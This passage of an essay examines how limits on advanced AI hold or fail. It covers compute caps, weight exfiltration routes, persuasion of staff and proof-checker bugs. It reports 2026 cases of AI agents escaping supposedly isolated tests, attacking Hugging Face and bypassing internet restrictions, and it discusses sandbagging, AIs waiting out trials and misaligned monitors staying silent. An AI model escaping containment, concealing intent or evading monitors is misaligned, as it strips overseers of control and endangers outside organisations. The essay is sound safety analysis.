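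To keep the margin constant, the council would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. With a *g* of 3, a cap of 10^24 operations would fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. A single chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second could perform that many in four months. With a *g* of 10, the cap would fall to 10^19, which the same chip could reach in seven hours. Lowering the cap works only while it is high enough that someone would notice a violation.

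### Limiting the research

Governments could try to keep a compute cap effective for longer by restricting research into better algorithms. The draft treaty does this, and Scher, who helped write it, has since examined how inspectors could verify such restrictions. But much of the research needs little compute. Scher calls a cluster with the power of eight Nvidia H100 chips effectively undetectable, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less than that. Inspectors would have the best chance of catching researchers when they test their results at scale, because that requires larger clusters.

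People may be easier to track than small experiments. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers at most have the skills to advance leading AI systems, so inspectors could concentrate on them and their employers. He lists 28 measures, including these:

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
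| Known AI developers | Resident auditors, registration of research plans, AI systems that check code for forbidden work |
| Declared chips | Reviews of training methods and data, or chips that run only approved models |
| The spread of knowledge | Keeping algorithms, data and AIs that can do AI research out of circulation |

Some of these measures have precedents. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and its financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Others are much less certain. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors demand short-notice access to any site in a member country, but no member has ever used that right. Scher includes polygraphs even though scientists haven't established that they work for screening staff. He also says several of the measures aren't ready to use and some may prove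 undesirable.

Inspectors could address the decay directly by testing a developer's new models and asking for an explanation if they were more capable than permitted methods should allow. A series of these tests would also give the council a current estimate of *g*, so it wouldn't have to rely on figures from before the agreement. The tests would have the same problems as any capability test, including sandbagging.

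Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, mostly because people and investors would stay away, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, a cap that would have lasted 2.6 years would last 26. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so a tenth of the effort might produce a third of the progress, and the cap would then last just under 8 years. That would still give governments about 5 more years, while a tenfold reduction in the cap adds only 1.3 years at a *g* of 6.

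These gains depend on the research needing scarce human experts. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people, with fewer legal and moral objections. But AI systems that do research are easy to copy, and small ones could run on home hardware. The AIs that check code for forbidden research would also have to be able to recognise it and reliable enough not to let it through.

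## Which limits hold against a mind more capable than the people who set them?

A compute cap becomes less effective as researchers find better methods, even if the AI under the cap does nothing. Many other limits fail only when someone finds a way around them, which a more capable mind is more likely to do. How much its intelligence helps depends on what the limit relies on. Intelligence can't overcome a physical law such as the speed of light, but a clever enough thief can probably open a safe.

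### From physical law to lack of skill

| What the limit rests on | Example | Could greater intelligence alone defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | A helper a kilometre away can't reply within a microsecond | No, unless physicists are wrong about the law |
| Information theory | A device can't store 1,000 blocks of random data in the space of 900 | No |
| Unproved assumptions in cryptography | A thief can't read encrypted weights without the key | Perhaps, by finding a faster algorithm |
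| Engineering | Nobody can open a sealed chip without wiping its keys | Yes, by finding a flaw |
| Observed lack of skill | A model failed every test of breaking into a bank | Yes, because a more intelligent model may simply have the skill |

The limit in the last row is the weakest, because a developer can lose it overnight by installing a better model, even if the chips, cables and building stay the same. An engineering limit is somewhat stronger, because a sealed enclosure doesn't weaken when the AI improves. But a more capable AI is more likely to notice any flaw the enclosure has had since it was made.

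Cryptography is in the middle because most encryption relies on problems that look hard but nobody has proved hard. Jevons thought nobody else would ever factorise his ten-digit number, and a phone can now do it in less than a thousandth of a second. Many systems still depend on the difficulty of factorising numbers hundreds of digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way to do it, but his method needs a large quantum computer, which engineers are still trying to build. A superintelligence might find a fast method for ordinary computers, or find that none exists. Until someone settles the question, one new method could break this kind of encryption without any new chips, so inspectors who count chips would not detect it.

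One-time pad encryption belongs in the second row. If the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, the encrypted message contains no information about the original except its length, so even a more capable reader can't work out anything else from it. But a terabyte of weights needs a terabyte of key, and someone has to guard the key instead of the weights.

Most real limits rest on several assumptions at once and are only as reliable as the weakest one. For example, the test that rules out a distant helper relies on the speed of light, but also on an accurate clock and on the verifier knowing which device is answering.

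### A bound that is firm but too loose

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

> *E* = *kT* ln 2

*T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, *E* is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that uses one watt, or one joule a second, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. For example, a computer that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 has lost track of which two numbers it added.

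Checking a building's power supply gives an inspector only a loose cap on computation, because physics allows far more operations per watt than an Nvidia H100 chip achieves. The H100 uses about 700 watts and does roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Landauer's limit would let a 700-watt computer erase 2.4 × 10^23 bits a second. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, that would be enough for 2.4 × 10^20 operations a second, or 240,000 times what the chip can do.

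Suppose the inspector confirms that a building gets no more than one kilowatt. On the same assumption about erasures, Landauer's limit means that 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's cap on a training run, would take at least 48 minutes there. One H100, which is all the supply can run, would take 32 years. The 32-year figure is the useful one, but it is an engineering limit, and better chips could shorten it by a very large factor before reaching Landauer's limit. In principle, a computer that never discards information could use less energy than Landauer's limit, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

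The same bound helps protect a key against guessing. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. If each guess erased only one bit, a computer running on the entire output of the Sun would need more than 10^22 years to try them all. A superintelligence would do no better by guessing, but it might find a weakness in the encryption method that makes most of the guesses unnecessary, or persuade someone to give it the key.

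### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A link that carries *C* bits per second needs at least *M*/*C* seconds to deliver *M* bits. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits, so it would take about 93 days to cross a link of one megabit per second and about 250 years at one kilobit per second. In the earlier example, inspectors and enforcers needed 8 months to find a violation and respond, so they would have time to respond before the transfer finished only if the weights were sent over the slower link.

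The calculation is correct for a terabyte, but a thief may not need to send that much. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits, and the model usually works almost as well. They can also distil a large model into a much smaller one. An AI could also explain to someone outside how to train a similar model, without sending any weights. The sizes below are illustrative.

| What crosses the link | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
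|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 250 years |
| The same weights, with a quarter of the bits | 250 gigabytes | 23 days | 63 years |
| A distilled model | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| Notes on how to train one | 1 megabyte | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |

The theorem is true in every row, but *M* shrinks. No theorem gives the smallest *M* that would be enough for a violation. That minimum depends on how good the best small model can be, which is a question about algorithms, and on how much the people outside already know.

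A slow network link doesn't limit how much data leaves a building if there is another route the inspectors didn't list. Someone can carry a one-terabyte drive out in a shirt pocket in a minute, and the network tap on the listed link would still correctly record one kilobit per second.

### Routes that nobody listed

The main difficulty with limiting a more capable mind is that designers can block only the routes they think of, even if they block each one with something as firm as a theorem. Premises 4 and 6 of the uranium argument, which ruled out substitutes and inventions, both amount to the claim that there is no other way. People can support such a claim by searching for another way and failing to find one, but that failure is weaker evidence if the AI is better at searching than they are.

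A simple model treats this as a yearly chance of discovery. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the AI finds an unlisted route in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if it hasn't already found one, and so on:

> Chance that the limit still holds after *n* years = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose *p* starts at 5 per cent. It might stay there if the operators keep the same model under the same conditions, but if they upgrade the model every year, *p* might double with each upgrade.

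| Years | Same model throughout | A better model every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | 68% |
| 4 | 81% | 41% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% |

Nobody knows *p* for any real limit, so the figures only show how the risk behaves. With a margin of 100 and a *g* of 6, a compute cap lasts 2.6 years, and freezing the AI under the cap wouldn't extend that, because the better methods may come from elsewhere. A limit that fails by discovery has no such predictable lifetime. It could fail on the first day or hold for fifty years, and an upgrade could raise the yearly chance of failure from 5 per cent to 80 per cent overnight. Operators should therefore look for new routes before every upgrade, even if they inspected the building recently.

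Running more copies, or letting each one think for longer, would also raise *p* without changing the weights. If an AI found a way round a limit but waited to use it, inspectors might not notice and could keep confirming for months that the limit was in place.

### Hacking skill in 2026

Tests of hacking skill give some idea of how fast *p* could rise for limits that rest on engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length for leading models was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year.

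If models can reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour, a lock that would take an expert 40 hours to defeat would hold for about three and a half years at the first rate of improvement and about two years at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these models had started a faster trend, partly because they completed nearly all the longest tasks in its tests. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI stresses that the curve isn't a forecast.

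A later test comes closer to measuring whether models can find routes that the testers haven't listed. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier practice networks for the model to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the design had also been through a security review. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential, with no hints about how.

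AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded against the same network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Such an abrupt change from one generation of models to the next looks much more like a jump in *p* than like gradual wear.

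Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and that progress still exceeded them. AISI specializes in measuring this skill, so others who set limits based on when they think models will gain a capability should not expect to forecast better.

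The result has important limitations. A set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without login details. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and no security staff were watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped design the network, warns that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

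Engadget reports a median of about 15 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. A hundred runs at that price would cost $16,800, so an attacker could afford to keep trying a much harder target even if most runs failed.

### Errors in the proof checkers

Tegmark's plan for provably safe AI relies on a small program that checks proofs. Such a program can have bugs even if the logic it applies is sound. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in proof checkers and found seven ways to make Rocq, one of the best known, accept a proof of a false statement. The mistakes were in Rocq's code, not in the logic behind it, and its developers have fixed them.

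Lean, the most widely used of these systems, had a similar problem that summer. On 22 July 2026 its developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it could already cheat in cruder ways. People who followed the recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs were safe.

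On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had made with AI assistance. It passed Lean's own checker and a slightly old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language and meant to catch what Lean's checker misses. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs, and that the old nanoda happened to accept the part of the proof that Lean's checker never inspected. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week, and Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

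De Moura rightly concludes that independent checkers still help, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each, but the benefit depends on the attacker's skill. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding a usable bug in each of two checkers, and the chances are independent, it can fool both 1 per cent of the time. If its chance against each checker is four times higher, at 40 per cent, it can fool both 16 per cent of the time, which is sixteen times as often.

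A false proof can also exploit a flaw outside the core of the checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described an apparently valid proof that exploited a flaw in how Lean handles text. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### People inside the boundary

Sending a terabyte over a link of one kilobit per second would take 250 years, but the link can carry about 20 words of English a second, far more than anyone can read. It therefore wouldn't keep an AI with something to gain from trying to persuade the person at the other end.

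*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study doesn't show that an AI could persuade a guard to smuggle out a drive, because the guard could go to prison, while a donor breaks no rule and risks very little. But it does make it harder to assume that staff will resist an AI just because no human has ever persuaded them.

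The number of staff matters as much as how well each one resists persuasion. Suppose 50 people have enough access to let something out, and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving in during the year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one gives in is 39 per cent. If a more persuasive AI raised each person's chance to 3 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 78 per cent. Operators can reduce this risk by giving access to fewer people and requiring two of them to approve anything that leaves. They can also restrict the AI to answers of a fixed form, such as "yes" or "no", though it could then do much less useful work.

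Haider cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader warning that an AI might exploit even a minimal channel to escape or manipulate its environment. Cutting the channel completely would prevent this, but then no one could benefit from the AI.

### Test systems that were not isolated

In 2026, several developers discovered that systems they believed they had sealed off were connected to the outside world. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, in an environment it believed contained them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were also supposed to be isolated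 from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that were meant to be contained. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By 25 September OpenAI had reported that an agent had contacted a chatbot outside the company during a training run that was supposed to restrict internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the contact to 20 September.

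In each case the first premise of the argument was false because the isolation described on paper didn't exist. The breaches didn't depend on a flaw in the idea of isolation itself. Anthropic attributed its breaches to mistakes in configuring the tests, and AISI made a similar mistake with Zero Energy, although its models had no internet connection. Such mistakes are ordinary, and most would have done no harm with a less capable system, but an agent that tries everything within reach turns an unnoticed mistake into a violation.

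OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents, and by then the victim had announced the attack. If the people who build an isolated system also certify its isolation, they need a way to find out that they are wrong before a stranger tells them. An outside team could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before any capable model runs there.

### If defenders have capable AI too

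Defenders can use AI to look for the same flaws. AI helped find most of these errors in the proof checkers, and developers have since fixed them. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug behind the false disproof. Defenders can also search a design for months before any dangerous AI encounters it, and can simplify it so that there is less to search.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of something important will pass Lean's recommended checks and then survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean users. Max thinks it will, because companies are starting to train AI by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained with rewards tend to learn to cheat. He adds, from his work in computer security, that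 some attacks exploit the physics of a chip, which no proof about the software takes into account.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code, also expects AIs to find more bugs and to cheat, but he is betting that people will catch them. To fool the checker, an attacker must put the proof into a plain file that can't run code, and defenders can examine that file in as many ways as they like. A trick that works on one tool usually looks odd in another. For example, when someone writes the false Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the faulty checker. Thomas also points out that Lean is finite, so even a clever AI has a limited number of places to hide a trick.

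His argument is strong for Lean, and it suggests building other limits around a narrow, inert channel that many independent tools can inspect. It is much weaker for a building with staff, wiring and suppliers. Even in software, a proof may not cover the whole program. *Who Watches the Watchers* discusses bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct, and argues that "the cost of discovering security bugs is collapsing".

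Defenders can use AI too, but when the most capable AI in the world is the one inside the boundary, only a copy of it would be as capable, and using a copy means relying on the honesty of the same AI they didn't trust. Companies defending themselves against criminals who use last year's models may not have this problem, since their own AI may be about as good. A weaker AI can still help, because checking a suspected flaw is often easier than finding it, but somebody has to suspect the flaw first.

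It also assumes that repairs reach everyone in time. Lean's fix took an hour to write, but the false disproof would still fool anyone who hadn't installed it. Haigh advises dealing with weaknesses within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but few organisations manage this. Sealed chips may take years to replace. Defenders also have to find every serious flaw, because a single one is enough for an attack.

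People would also have to understand what their AI had done for them. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 about companies that use AI to develop AI. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies will have to leave checking to other AI systems if models produce more code and experiments than people can check, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AISI's leaders acknowledge in the letter that they don't know when or how much progress will speed up.

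Haider thinks complete containment is impossible, and would put less effort into perfecting the barrier and more into noticing when an AI departs from its expected behaviour. In the discovery model, that means accepting that *p* will never be zero and making sure somebody finds out soon after the AI makes a discovery.

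## What do limits cost, and where are promises still needed?

An AI with very little computing power or data has few ways round its limits, but it may also be of little use. Bostrom calls this kind of restriction "stunting" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Operators might run the AI on slow hardware, give it little memory or let it see only certain data. In a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher writes that an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicaps.

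Competition makes the dilemma worse. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that limits may only stall a dangerous AI, because an unrestricted one will overtake it as soon as somebody else is less careful. The notes also suggest, more hopefully, that a limited AI might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one without limits, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Which is right depends largely on the work people want the AI to do.

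### One laboratory, two uses

Imagine a hospital that uses an AI to design vaccines. The vaccine work needs an amount *a* of some resource, and making a biological weapon needs an amount *b*. A cap *X* rules out the weapon without getting in the hospital's way only if:

> *a* ≤ *X* < *b*

If the weapon needs less than the vaccine, no such cap exists. The entries below are illustrative.

| Resource | What the vaccine work needs | What a weapon needs | Can a cap separate them? |
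|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^22 operations | 10^20 operations | No |
| Knowledge | How the virus infects cells | Much the same knowledge | Hardly |
| Network access | Published papers | Contact with outside suppliers | Yes, if the hospital loads a copy of the papers and cuts the connection |
| Laboratory materials | Harmless fragments of the virus | The live virus | Yes, if the laboratory keeps no live virus |

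The hospital would do best to leave the computer alone and check the freezer. But if it made a vaccine from a weakened live virus, the last row would no longer separate the two uses either.

Limits on an AI's knowledge may be less precise than they look. Bostrom considers an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry (peptides are short chains of the building blocks of proteins). According to Danaher's summary for IEET, he doubts this would be safe. The data might imply facts about other subjects or be useful in other fields for reasons people don't understand, and a very intelligent AI could work out a lot by reasoning alone.

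One commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed a much wider ban on subjects including weapons, genetics and programming languages. The commenter thought such an AI would still make an excellent service robot. But it couldn't help the hospital design vaccines, because that requires genetics. Another commenter doubted that the ban on programming could work, because analysing structure is probably integral to general intelligence.

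When no cap can block the harmful use while allowing the useful one, the hospital can either give up the project or rely on the AI's good conduct. Promises are still needed for much of the most valuable work, because an AI that can do advanced biology probably has most of what it needs to misuse that knowledge.

### Who can lift the limits

A limit gives power to whoever can relax it. For example, OpenAI decides which organisations may use GPT-Rosalind-6, its biology model that refuses fewer questions. A hospital that OpenAI turned down would have to use a model that refuses more. OpenAI may have good reasons for each decision, but the hospital still depends on what OpenAI decides.

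Mohseni proves a related result about humans who supply something an AI needs. They have leverage over the AI only if it can't get that thing elsewhere. Suppose an AI would pay up to 30 units for electricity, and three identical power companies would each accept anything above 5. The companies would undercut one another until the price was about 5, however badly the AI needed the power. If they formed a coalition, they could hold out for more.

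A small group could control what an AI depends on, most obviously chips and data centres. Mohseni computed an example in which such a group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans, even if the AI cares nothing for people. Everyone else needs the AI to be highly aligned much earlier, assuming that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Average wealth could then rise while most people became poorer. He compares this to states that get little of their income from taxes, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

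A cap on compute could protect people from an AI while leaving them dependent on the cap's owners. Requiring several parties to approve any change would help, but it would also slow changes that everyone needed. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* objected to how often the other readers wrote "we". The commenter wrote that politics always includes a "them", and that even within one country, security agencies compete and keep secrets from each other.

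### What humans promise the AI

An AI that accepts limits is relying on humans to relax them later. Humans may not need its consent while it runs on their machines, but an AI that expects to be restricted forever has less reason to cooperate and more reason to try to escape the limits.

In an example from the essay that compared a promise with a locked safe, an AI works under close monitoring, with little network access, and needs human approval for everything it does. Its operators have told it that these restrictions are temporary, but they change jobs every couple of years, and their successors never made that promise. A successor who lifts a restriction takes the blame if something goes wrong, so restrictions tend to stay.

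The AI therefore asks for published exit criteria, written as a program it can read line by line. The program sets out the conditions for lifting each restriction and alerts the public if they are met but the restriction isn't lifted. For the vaccine AI, one criterion might be that after 24 months without an undeclared order, it may buy materials on an approved list without a signature.

Exit criteria like these fix the conditions in advance, so nobody can quietly add another later, and they make a broken promise visible. But they can't force anyone to keep the promise. In 2016, after attackers drained the DAO, Ethereum users altered the blockchain to give investors their money back, even though the DAO's program had run exactly as written. A large enough group of people can override any program. Still, a deal is worth much more to the AI if several heads of state would have to abandon it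 together than if a single employee could cancel it.

The AI would also have trouble checking that its operators were running the program. Trusted hardware might help, but nobody has solved this problem. An AI may also have reason to doubt whatever people tell it, because Anthropic has published research in which it trained models on invented documents to see how the falsehoods affected their reasoning.

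Published criteria have a cost for humans too. They tell a dishonest AI exactly how long it has to behave.

Bostrom describes another scheme that depends on a human promise. Before building the AI, its makers generate a series of secret numbers, then design the AI to want them more than anything else. The first number gives it 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on, so it has little reason to make long-term plans. If the makers catch the AI trying to seize the numbers, they destroy the numbers. The AI will cooperate if it believes that misbehaving carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next number and that cooperating carries a risk of less than 1 per cent.

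The humans still have to hand over the numbers. As Danaher explains for IEET, Bostrom worries that the AI might come to distrust the humans, or fear that they will fall ill or lose power, and take precautions that threaten everyone. If Bostrom is right, humans are in more danger from the AI when they can't make believable promises.

### Agreeing early

In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them better off than before only if their leverage is large enough:

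> share of output the AI would lose without humans + share humans could destroy > share of resources humans need

Suppose humans need 20 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. At first, the AI would lose 25 per cent of its output without them, and they could destroy another 5 per cent in a conflict. This gives them leverage of 30 per cent, so an acceptable deal is possible. Some years later, the AI would lose only 5 per cent without them. Its output has also grown fivefold, so the same damage would destroy only 1 per cent of it. Human leverage has fallen to 6 per cent, well below the 20 per cent they need, and the AI would no longer agree to the deal.

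The argument for making agreements early depends on this decline. Mohseni points out that even with a device that commits the AI to future terms, the two sides must still negotiate those terms. If they wait, the AI will negotiate from a stronger position.

He finds a similar problem with oversight. Some people value both what an AI can give them and the ability to correct it. Once the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will let them keep that ability only if it cares enough about them. The more likely they are to use it, the more the AI has to care. In one illustration, a 10 per cent chance of correction requires an alignment of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 90 per cent chance requires 0.64.

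One objection to setting terms early is that humans will set them for their own benefit. An AI's agreement means little if it agreed because its makers could switch it off, and the terms may be unjust if AIs have interests that matter morally. An AI that would do better without the agreement also has a reason to look for a way out, even if it feels no resentment, and harsh terms strengthen that reason.

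The two sides could agree to review the terms every few years. This would be fairer, but it would give up most of the advantage of agreeing early, because the AI would be stronger at each review. A more promising compromise would be to fix a minimum for each side now and leave everything above it open. Humans might insist on keeping enough to live well and on being consulted about successor systems, and the AI might get a guaranteed date for its first review. The essay on precommitments warns that a tool that lets either side make binding offers can also let it make binding threats, so the tool's designers should make cooperation the easier use.

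### AI that follows treaties

An agreement with an AI, or between states that use AI, could also be built into the AI's behaviour. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. The agent would still be able to break the treaty, so this is a promise of restraint, though other states might be able to test it.

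The proposal addresses two worries. The first is that inspectors who monitor everything a government does with its AI may learn its secrets. Agents that refuse forbidden orders might need less monitoring. The second is that a loyal agent, which Maas and Olasunkanmi call an AI henchman, might break a treaty without orders because it thinks its government would benefit. Other states couldn't tell this from a deliberate violation and might assume it was one. Machines also seem easier to corrupt than people. In experiments the paper cites, they complied with requests to cheat far more often than human helpers did.

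In one possible design, the agent reasons in writing before it acts:

1. It looks for anything in its goal or its plan that might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible ways to read it.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty has set up.
4. It decides whether the risk of a breach is acceptable, and refuses if it isn't.

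If a treaty banned weapons research and a scientist asked the vaccine AI to predict how a virus could become more infectious, the AI would have to decide, as a human lawyer would, whether the work counted as defence or weapons research. Reasoning this way about every action would take a lot of resources, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could use quick judgement in ordinary cases and reuse earlier reasoning in common ones.

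AI models still face technical hurdles in legal work. AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a 2025 student competition in international law earned average to superior scores, but the judges found the legal analysis weak. Models also invent sources, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about unwritten international law, the models described the correct method but didn't follow it. They drew on material such as reports by non-profit organisations instead of evidence of what states do. The models' written reasoning would have misled a reader about how they reached their answers.

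Models also tend to give users the answers those users want. If two governments used treaty-following agents, each government's agent might interpret the treaty as permitting whatever that government was planning to do. An agent could also follow the treaty only when its situation looks like a test. And each state would have to verify that the other was running, and kept running, the agreed agent with the agreed instructions. That part of the promise needs a certificate, which would have all the problems of attestation.

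The legal questions are easier to resolve. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the scheme could work even if states don't settle whether a government is responsible when its agent breaks the treaty, but would work better if they did. They favour treating the agent's acts as the state's own, under an updated reading of the existing rules on state responsibility, and see no need to make agents legal persons. The parties also have to choose between the standard rules for interpreting treaties and special rules with their own court. They must decide which agents the treaty covers, or a government could give the forbidden work to an uncovered agent in another department.

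### Three ways to run the laboratory

The hospital's five-year vaccine project can show, with invented figures, what limits and promises are worth in combination. Under strict limits, the AI proposes designs and people carry out every experiment, and the project is worth 20 units a year. If the AI runs the laboratory itself, the project is worth 100 units a year. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI is untrustworthy and would misuse the laboratory at once, ending the project and causing a loss of 3,000 units.

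The hospital could keep the limits for all five years, or accept the AI's promise and lift them on the first day. It could also keep them for two years while it tests the AI, then lift them if the AI passes. A trustworthy AI always passes, and an untrustworthy one stays under the limits if it fails.

| Arrangement | If the AI is trustworthy | If it isn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
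| A promise alone | 500 | −3,000 | −200 |
| Two years of limits, with tests that catch 90 per cent of untrustworthy AIs | 340 | 100 if caught, −2,960 if not | 231 |
| The same, with tests that catch 50 per cent | 340 | 100 if caught, −2,960 if not | −14 |
| The same, with tests that catch none | 340 | −2,960 | −320 |

With good tests, the combined arrangement is the best of the three. The limits also need to last only as long as the testing. A compute cap whose hundredfold margin wears out in 2.6 years would be nearly useless as a permanent safeguard, but it would outlast two years of testing.

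This beats limits alone only if the tests catch at least 69 per cent of untrustworthy AIs. If they catch none, the hospital does even worse than if it had trusted the AI from the start, because it has also lost two years of good work. The hospital's decision therefore depends on whether an AI's behaviour under limits predicts its behaviour without them.

### Is good behaviour under a limit evidence?

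The argument that it isn't starts with the possibility that an untrustworthy AI will behave well while it waits. If every untrustworthy AI did this, two years of perfect behaviour would not change the hospital's 20 per cent estimate. Patell and Guest give another reason for doubt, which applies even to a sincere party. No official has ever held the kind of power that advanced AI might give a country, so rivals can learn little from a government's behaviour today about how it would use that power. Similarly, nobody can see how an AI will use its own laboratory until it has one, and the AI may not know either.

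However, waiting takes patience, self-control and a belief that the limits will eventually be lifted, and not every untrustworthy AI will have all three. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. Waiting is also risky for an AI whose developer may replace it. If the chance of replacement is 30 per cent a year, the AI has only a 49 per cent chance of still being in use after a two-year trial, so it might act early and get caught. An AI that expected its successor to have the same aims would have less reason to hurry.

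A trial under limits is good at exposing careless or impatient AIs, but much worse at exposing one that can plan for years. More capable AIs are probably better at planning, so a clean record becomes weaker evidence as AIs improve, which is when people would most like to rely on it.

Operators can strengthen the evidence by lifting the limits in small steps. The vaccine AI might first order harmless materials, then run one machine during the day, then run it overnight. Each step shows how the AI behaves with slightly more freedom, and the loss from an early betrayal would be far below 3,000. A patient AI could still wait until the last step to betray its operators. They could try to catch it with a fake opportunity, such as a door that seems unlocked, though models are getting better at recognising tests.

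The hospital would also have to keep monitoring after lifting the last limit, because developers keep producing new versions of their models. In Mohseni's model of many competing AIs, aligned ones leave some resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything, which helps them spread. Suppose aligned AIs give up 20 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take half of their resources. Misaligned AIs then lose 25 per cent on average and die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, some will be misaligned and won't report anything. Once more than a fifth of the population is misaligned, the monitors catch too few and misaligned AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.
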